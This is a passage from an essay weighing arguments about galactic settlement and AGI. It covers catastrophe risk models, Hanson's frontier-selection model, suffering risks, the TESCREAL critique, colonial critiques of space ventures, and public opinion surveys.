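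In Stone's argument, one settlement is enough to start such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. If each of N independent settlements has a chance p of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one has done so after t centuries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ. With 100 billion settlements and a one-in-a-trillion chance for each, the result is about 10% in the first century and more than 99% after fifty.

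In a comment on Stone's post, Toby Ord combined the protection and the danger in a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors elsewhere can resettle a lost planet, so local disasters end civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century.

| Settled planets | All destroy themselves in one century | One destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
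|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

With these invented figures, six planets are safest. For 100 billion settled systems to have a total risk of 1% a century, each would need a risk of about one in ten trillion. Ord is unsure whether the risk can be made that low.

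The best reply, from another commenter, Michael St Jules, is that the settlements' chances of triggering vacuum decay are not independent, because they all depend on the same laws of physics, which we don't fully know. If those laws make decay impossible to trigger, a hundred billion settlements could try for ever without succeeding. In the survey that *Vacuum Decay* reports, experts gave an average chance of 46% that space could decay at all and, if so, 19% that somebody with arbitrarily advanced technology could set it off. Multiplying the averages gives about 9%, which is only a rough guide because the answers varied widely, but it is far from near-certainty. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that space is unstable higher, at about 90%, but still concludes that triggering its decay is probably impossible even for a civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy.

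Stone put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, partly because he thinks sufficiently advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, countered that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden also expects an advanced civilisation to find and destroy hostile replicators before they become dangerous. Stone thinks a weapon that can redesign itself will eventually beat any defence, but he admits that most people he has asked disagree.

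A very large civilisation would also have parts too far apart for any single disaster to reach them all. If people settled galaxies ten billion light-years away in opposite directions, the two groups would be twenty billion light-years apart. Space is expanding too fast for even a disaster spreading at light speed to cross that gap.

These replies make Stone's claim weaker than his title suggests, and he explained in the comments that by "probably" he meant just over 50%. His list could still be missing the worst danger. He guesses that he has named fewer than half of the disasters that could destroy a galactic civilisation, just as an ancient Roman would have done badly at listing the risks of AI.

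### Rules that travel with the settlers

Stone wants people to ban interstellar travel until they have a system of government that could prevent such disasters. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to catastrophe, detect and stop anyone who took one, and be impossible to overthrow. He says some of these requirements "basically describe God".

Several commenters thought the problem was easier than that. One of them, Buck, suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to make them obey the law. Ord has long favoured a common constitution that would forbid attacks, certain weapons and improper seizures of territory. Combining these ideas might make it possible to enforce rules without a central government. Before departure, people would agree on a short list of forbidden acts. Every ship would carry the list, along with machines that could inspect new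 factories and laboratories and shut them down. The machines wouldn't need permission from Earth, so the communication delay wouldn't prevent enforcement.

Such monitors would have to be extremely reliable. If one in a billion failed, about 250 of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would have no supervision. Neighbouring systems could check one another, but they would need the means to intervene, such as a beam that can stop a rogue laboratory, and that beam can also destroy a peaceful city.

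The list would also need updating as people learned more physics. Stone suggests sending amendments out from the centre at the speed of light. A settlement 30,000 light-years away would then keep enforcing the old law for 30,000 years after the centre had changed it. And if a tyrant captured the centre and sent out a false amendment, nothing could overtake the message to cancel it. Requiring several distant settlements to approve each change would make a false amendment harder to issue, though it could delay every reform by thousands of years.

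Aviel Parrack, another commenter, disliked a powerful government in space because it might become a tyranny, but he came to think people might need one anyway. He wants machines to hold most of the force, with almost no discretion over how to use it. This is attractive if the rules cover only a few catastrophic acts. The more they cover, the more of settlers' lives would fall under laws that dead people wrote and machines enforce, and settlers would have nowhere to escape to.

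Ord suggests reducing what the machines have to police. Some star systems could have no people and only produce energy or happiness. In others, people could live with fairly simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. A civilisation could then use billions of stars while only a few places could start a catastrophe.

All of this depends on who leaves first. Stone thinks a later, faster mission could catch up with slow early settlers and bring them into the system. A ship that left ten years after a rival and flew at 80% of light speed would overtake one flying at 50% about thirteen light-years from Earth. But nobody could catch a probe already travelling at 99%, so one early launch by someone who rejected the rules could put a large part of the universe outside them.

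### The fastest spreaders

Even settlements that never fight might compete by spreading. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who send "seeds" to new stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. He argues that if nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, selection will eventually determine how people on the frontier behave, because only those who move on fastest stay there.

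Suppose stars are five light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of light speed, so each hop takes fifty years. A patient group spends fifty years making each new world pleasant before launching again, so its frontier moves at 5% of light speed. A hasty group launches after ten years, so its frontier moves at 8.3%. After 10,000 years, the hasty group has travelled about 830 light-years and the patient group at most 500. Nearly four-fifths of the stars within the hasty group's range are still beyond the patient group's reach.

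Selection favours haste even if nobody values it for its own sake, because groups will differ and the descendants of whichever group moved on soonest will settle the next star. If stripping a system bare lets settlers launch more seeds or faster ones, selection favours that too, even if it leaves nothing worth having behind. This stripping is the "burning" in Hanson's title. Strong defences make the problem worse, because arriving early is worth even more if the first settlers can hold a star for ever.

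Selection needs many generations to work. *Space races* notes that crossing the Milky Way in five-light-year hops would take 20,000 generations, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly straight to their targets and need only two or three. Long-range settlement, it says, uses limited resources and gives competitive pressure little time to act. It adds that the long-range plan was not designed for speed, so groups racing each other might do something different.

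A society with good values may also be able to expand almost as fast as one without them. If it wanted happy lives, it could launch its probes first and build its cities afterwards. If the launches used six hours of its star's output, it would still have billions of years of starlight for whatever it cared about. The hasty group in the example wins because it skips forty years of preparation at every stop, but a patient group could do that preparation after launching. The serious losses come if using more resources always makes expansion faster, because a settlement that saves anything for its people would then lose the next star to one that puts everything into expansion.

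Enforceable claims to stars would remove the reason to race. Alternatively, settlers could agree beforehand on how fast to go. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. On the frontier model, that era would come early, while everyone still lived close enough together to make an agreement and punish anyone who left without one.

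### Would expansion multiply suffering?

Life in peaceful settlements could still be terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that colonising space would probably multiply suffering even if people stayed in control.

One way settlement could spread suffering is through wildlife. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, but if the population is stable, only about two from her whole life survive to breed. Nearly all the others die young, many of them eaten. Nobody knows how much young fish or insects can feel, but if they feel anything, a wild ecosystem may contain far more suffering than joy. Settlers who turned barren planets into copies of Earth would spread such ecosystems across the galaxy, probably thinking they were doing something beautiful. They could instead live in orbiting habitats,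 among gardens with few wild animals.

Digital minds could suffer in much larger numbers. Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10²⁵ of them. If their owners mistreated only one in a billion, 10¹⁶ would suffer, more than a million times the number of people now alive. The victims might be workers, or simulated characters whose makers never asked whether they could feel.

People might also create suffering deliberately, as a threat against anyone who cares about it. Such threats should be harder to use between stars, because a blackmailer a hundred light-years away would wait two centuries for an answer and could demand little except information or a change in behaviour. Within a star system, threats would work as quickly as they do on Earth.

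Distance would also prevent rescue. If people a thousand light-years away began torturing digital minds, the news would take a thousand years to reach us, and rescuers travelling at 80% of light speed would take another 1,250 years to arrive. They would then have to defeat a defender with the resources of a whole star. Parrack raised this against the common view that strong defences are good, pointing out that they protect torturers as well as everyone else.

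*Omelas and Space Colonization* takes its title from Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. It argues that more computing power means more ability to create suffering, and that no precaution can reduce the risk of a terrible future to zero. For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, these claims are nearly enough reason to oppose expansion.

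Most people would accept some risk of a bad future for a chance at a good one. How much they would accept depends on how they weigh the two, so people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether to expand. Suppose expansion leads either to a wonderful future or to one full of suffering, and staying at home has zero value. Someone who thinks the bad future is as bad as the good one is good should favour expansion if the chance of the bad one is below 50%. If they think it is ten times as bad, the chance has to be below about 9%, and if a hundred times, below about 1%.

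The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include both very good and very bad futures. The paper says that preventing extinction makes both more likely, but often doesn't reliably improve the odds of a good future over a bad one. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and expects people to become kinder can still favor preventing extinction. Ćirković agrees that suffering belongs in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but doesn't think it outweighs the good.

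Staying at home might also leave the galaxy to another civilisation. Wiblin says that whether humans should settle it depends on whether we are better than the civilisation that would otherwise do so later. If we are more careful than average about suffering, our absence could make things worse. But if nobody else is out there, which Sandberg and colleagues think quite possible, the galaxy would stay empty and nothing in it would suffer, so someone who puts preventing suffering first would have no reason to settle it.

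## Whose interests does the promise serve?

Nobody is likely to reach another star for decades, but some critics think that promising to do so already has political effects on Earth. They argue that the promise draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and that it lends authority to those who expect to build and own the technology. Some also say it repeats the habits of European colonists, who treated other people's land as empty and available to them.

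These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. A meeting, a payment or a person's own account can show that an idea influenced that person, but it is much harder to show why they promote it. Two ideas can also be similar without either having influenced the other.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The best-known version of the critique comes from Émile Torres, who also wrote about war between settlements, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. In a 2024 paper, they ask why so many companies are trying to build AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

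TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed an acronym because the same people belonged to several of the movements. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with a leading effective altruist organisation.

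In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) describes how Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They trace a line from eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, to transhumanists, who want to improve it with technology, and then to people who want to build a mind better than any human one. They also quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members of these movements and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and IQ.

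There is good evidence that these ideas helped to launch at least two of the companies now trying to build AGI, DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to found. He and Legg used the occasion to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

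The link with eugenics is much weaker evidence of anyone's motives today. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists too, and using their methods in a drug trial doesn't make it a eugenic project. To show that the old attitudes survive, Gebru and Torres have to rely on the remarks they quote, which can't establish how common such views are. That would take a survey comparing members of these movements with, say, other engineers.

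One of their arguments is a good reason for caution regardless of this history or what AI developers believe about space settlement. Engineers can test a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays, but they can't fully test a system meant for any job, because nobody can list everything it might do.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both seem to a medieval peasant to be believers in liberal democracy.

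Brennan objects that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to redesign people or settle space. The reply appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, but those ties have no bearing on whether it is right, just as the identity of DeepMind's early backers has no bearing on whether AGI would be good.

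### Does it crowd out present harms?

In TIME's profile, Gebru says that companies hide how much their machines depend on people. Many of these people live in poorer countries and have badly paid, insecure jobs. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, whom DAIR quotes, thinks people would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude if justice governed the conversation.

DAIR also mentions the $7 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted to raise for AI chips. At the prices given earlier, that would pay for more than 180 years of desalinated water for everyone who lacks safe drinking water. But investors in chips expect a profit, and few of them would otherwise have spent the money on water. To show that the promise diverts money, a critic has to show where the money would have gone without it.

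Charity is a better test, because donors do choose between causes. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support both charities for people alive now and work on the far future. That limits the diversion but doesn't rule it out, because a donor can't spend the same dollar on AI safety and malaria nets. Whether the choice is a mistake depends mostly on the factual question of how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next few decades.

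Effects on public attention are easier to study. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that talk about AI's future distracts people from its present harms. But the experiments tested warnings of catastrophe rather than hopeful visions, and ordinary readers don't decide which research gets funding.

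Inside the field, the complaint is more plausible. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that a researcher could once ignore people who talked about saving humanity from superintelligence. Now, she said, they were at the forefront of the funding and in effect preventing her from doing her job. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included Gebru and Torres's paper. Burrell and Metcalf argue that a small group of rich industrialists appears to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. All three are well placed to notice such pressure, but they are also parties to the dispute, and nobody seems to have measured how many papers went unwritten because of it.

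### Salvation and wealth

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, focuses on who gains power from the promise. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes a belief in salvation through technology that suits technology billionaires because it turns every problem into a technical one, calls for the endless growth their companies depend on, and offers an escape from limits such as death.

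Becker supports this with interviews and physics. He argues that even just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth was a far better place to live than Mars is. He also attacks the case for space made by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin. Bezos says that if energy use keeps growing by a few per cent a year, people will need to cover the whole Earth in solar panels within a few hundred years. He concludes that civilisation must expand into space or accept "rationing and stasis".

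Becker objects that exponential growth would soon use up the resources of space as well. If energy use grew 3% a year, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in about a thousand years, and that of the whole Milky Way about 800 years later. Nobody could cross the galaxy in that time. So growth at that rate has to stop whether or not people leave Earth, though a thousand years is a long delay.

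The physics can show that a promise is unrealistic or badly reasoned, but not that anyone makes it in order to stay rich. The best evidence of motive is what the billionaires have said. In 2021, answering a complaint about billionaires and inequality, Musk wrote, "I am accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary". His reply is a clear example of what Little and Winch argue in a piece for PERC, a research centre at Goldsmiths, University of London, that stories about space are central to how he and Bezos legitimise their wealth and power.

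But both men seem sincere. Bezos talked about space colonies in a speech at his high school graduation, before he had a fortune to defend. Another PERC essay repeats an account in which Musk went into the rocket business after finding that NASA had no schedule for getting to Mars. Sincere beliefs can still serve the interests of the people who hold them, and the public may find it harder to refuse a billionaire who seems sincere than one who seems cynical.

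A vision can have political effects without anyone planning them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of *sociotechnical imaginaries*, shared pictures of the future that shape what governments fund and regulate. If ministers believe that superintelligence will come soon and bring either ruin or plenty, they will probably listen most to the people building it.

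It is hard to say how much of that authority comes from the vision. Atal, Utrata and colleagues edited a forum that considers the ideas of technology oligarchs together with their control over infrastructure and political institutions. Governments would need Musk's rockets and satellites even if nobody believed in a city on Mars, so discrediting the vision might reduce his power very little.

### Does it matter who is promising?

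The interests of the people making a claim matter more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a Dyson swarm, but believing a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 requires much more trust in the forecaster. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, compares Hassabis's forecast with those of other executives, who tend to combine a confident prediction with an arbitrary timetable. Since a company that seems close to AGI can attract more money and staff, it is reasonable to discount such dates somewhat, but not to assume that the forecasts are wrong.

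Many people who want the far future to go well also oppose racing towards it. Yudkowsky wants to stop, Bostrom puts safety far ahead of speed, and Ord wants a long reflection first. Hassabis himself has called for restraint and proposed an American standards body. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that, under his plan, laboratories would show the body new models thirty days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

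Torres replies that the people who want to build AGI quickly and the people who want to stop have more or less the same vision of the future. This is largely true, but anyone who criticizes the promise as a political act in the present has to distinguish a ban on AGI from a race to build it. Torres's historical argument is stronger. OpenAI's founders were partly trying to keep Google from controlling AGI, and if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence, warnings about superintelligence helped start the race that Yudkowsky now wants to end.

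Brennan also asks what harm might follow from Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation. For most of history, about half of all children died before the age of fifteen, and premature babies today depend on machines that earlier innovation made possible. Torres may mean only the most dangerous technologies, in which case Torres and cautious longtermists disagree much less than the acronym suggests.

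### Is space an empty frontier?

Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, thinks the space race inherited its sense of mission from Christian imperialism. In *Astrotopia* (2022), she traces it to the fifteenth-century popes who authorised Portugal and Spain to take the lands of non-Christians, and to Americans' later belief that God had destined them to settle the continent. She also argues that when Christianity displaced religions whose followers saw spirits in rivers and stones, people came to treat the natural world as things to use instead of as persons.

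Some of the borrowing is open, as when President Trump told Congress in 2020 that Americans had a "manifest destiny in the stars". The wider religious explanation is weaker, because China is also planning a base on the Moon, and its leaders are presumably not motivated by biblical ideas.

The obvious reply is that colonialism was terrible because of what it did to people, and Mercury has no inhabitants. Even Deudney, who opposes large-scale expansion, writes that settling the solar system would be "colonialism without imperialism and without guilt".

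Alina Utrata's *Engineering Territory* (2023, corrected 2025) examines what it means to call the Moon "empty". People can treat the Moon as a light, which everyone uses and nobody owns. American law lets them treat pieces of it as objects that a company can dig up and sell. In 2022 the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed treating it as territory and allocating plots. Some communities regard it as an ancestor or a divine being, in which case owning any of it would be wrong. Being able to reach the Moon doesn't settle which of these views is right, and each gives people different rights against one another. On this view, calling the Moon an empty frontier favours those who want to divide it into property.

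Utrata compares today's companies with those that once ran colonies. In the sixteenth century Humphrey Gilbert granted huge areas of North America that he had never seen. Early in the next century Coinneach Mackenzie, a Highland leader, bought up the shares of a failed colonial venture in the Hebrides and used its supposed rights to win royal recognition of his own claim to the land. His family ruled there for about two hundred years. A Mars company might likewise leave somebody with valuable legal rights even if nobody ever lived there.

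The comparison is mostly one of resemblance, and Utrata accepts that it is imperfect, since modern states are far stronger than the monarchies that chartered those companies. But some of the evidence shows more than that:

- Bezos attended Gerard O'Neill's lectures at Princeton and still cites his ideas. In the fictional part of O'Neill's book, a corporation runs the settlements and gives the settlers some freedom as long as profits stay high.
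- The terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, have asked customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority.
- In 2009 Thiel named cyberspace, outer space and floating cities at sea as possible routes of escape from politics as it exists.

The O'Neill connection shows influence, and Thiel's essay comes as close to a stated motive as this literature gets. The Starlink clause can't bind a government, but it does suggest what the company would like. Settlers who relied on that company for air would find it hard to strike or leave. (The 2025 correction withdrew a quotation wrongly attributed to one of Thiel's books and replaced it with milder words from another, which slightly weakens the case about his motives.)

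People on Earth can also lose land to a space programme. In the 1980s Brazil moved about 300 families, descendants of escaped slaves, to make way for its launch centre at Alcântara, and in 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Brazil had violated the communities' rights. The centre was a government project, unconnected to billionaires or space settlement. The harm depends on where people build launch sites, and they could choose those sites more fairly.

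The frontier argument is strongest when applied to probes sent to other galaxies, though critics apply it to them least often. Many of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would travel for billions of years, and the first animals appeared on Earth only about 600 million years ago. A galaxy that is lifeless when a probe leaves could therefore have inhabitants by the time it arrives. Anyone who programmed the probe to dismantle whatever it landed on would be assuming, as Gilbert did, that they had the right to give away land they had never seen.

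Within the solar system, the injustice would be to everyone who had an equal claim and got nothing. This is a serious problem of fair division, as the case of Mercury showed, but people can object to it without deciding whether it counts as colonialism.

### What do people want?

Hassabis says that "we" will travel to the stars. Surveys provide some evidence about whether other people want to go. The table gives results from the Pew Research Center and Gallup, two polling organisations, and from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions.

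| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, May–June 2023 | 10,329 American adults | How high a priority should NASA give to each of its possible tasks? | Top priority: asteroids that could hit Earth 60%, astronauts to the Moon 12%, astronauts to Mars 11% |
| Pew, August–October 2024 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | What effect will AI have on the United States over twenty years? | Positive: public 17%, experts 56% |
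| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% |
| Gallup, August 2013 | About 1,000 employed Americans | Would you keep working if you won $10 million in a lottery? | Yes: 68% |

The wording of the questions makes these results much less decisive than they first appear as evidence that most Americans don't share the vision. Pew asked about Mars as a priority for NASA, and someone who wants a city there could still want to stop asteroids first. The 64% includes people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe, so Hassabis himself could honestly give that answer.

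The lottery question describes one rich person in a world where everyone else still works and work is still useful, which is very different from a world where machines do everything better. Economists who followed Swedish lottery winners found that most kept working but earned somewhat less, so people's answers may be roughly accurate for the case they were asked to imagine.

All four surveys polled Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's people. The surveys also record what people think now, when most have barely considered the question. Opinions might change a lot with reflection, or if the technology worked. Majorities, like experts, can also be wrong about what would be good.

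Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they are also more likely to gain from it. Either difference could explain the gap between the two groups, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

### Keeping the hope

Visions of a better world have moved people to work for change. After Edward Bellamy published *Looking Backward*, an 1888 novel set in a prosperous and equal Boston in the year 2000, readers founded more than 150 clubs to campaign for its ideas. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* makes a similar case for today, and suggests that the left could find an optimistic story in "abundance", which champions technology and growth. But hope can also lead people to wait for a better future instead of working for it. Someone who takes Musk's advice not to save for retirement, for example, may see little reason to fight for a better pension.

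Salon (2023) warns that every utopia raises the question of who gets in and who stays out. It interviews Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant who prefers "protopia", a term she adapted from the writer Kevin Kelly. Her version aims for an inclusive future that restores nature, and avoids the choice between paradise and disaster.

Cave wants to keep the word "utopia" but change how people use it. His September 2026 essay calls for a "pragmatic utopianism" that combines hope with humility, a lesson he draws from the last century's disasters. A pragmatic utopian would use AGI to help create the conditions for people to flourish, and Cave insists that people must decide which transformations they want.

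The philosopher Karl Popper reached a related view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), though he was less willing than Cave to imagine what society should eventually become. He argued that rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint requires a few people to hold great power, and that when the result is bad, nobody can tell which part of the plan failed. He preferred to fix one evil at a time and watch what happened. By that standard, ending water shortages is a much better goal than colonising the galaxy, because people can see within a few years whether it is working and stop if it isn't.

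The essay's publisher, the DeepMind Institute, belongs to Google DeepMind, and Hassabis, Legg and their colleague James Manyika wrote the essay that introduces the institute. A company building AGI benefits when a respected academic describes how AGI could help to make a better world. But Cave works at Cambridge, and his record makes it hard to dismiss him as a publicist. His 2020 paper, *The Problem with Intelligence*, described how people had used the idea of intelligence to justify colonialism and eugenics, a history that Gebru and Torres later covered much of too.

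Gebru and Torres would still object to Cave's starting point. He asks what people should want if AGI is going to transform society, while they ask whether anyone should build it. People who would rather have safe water, shorter working hours and no AGI are also choosing a future, but an essay cannot oblige DeepMind to accept their choice.
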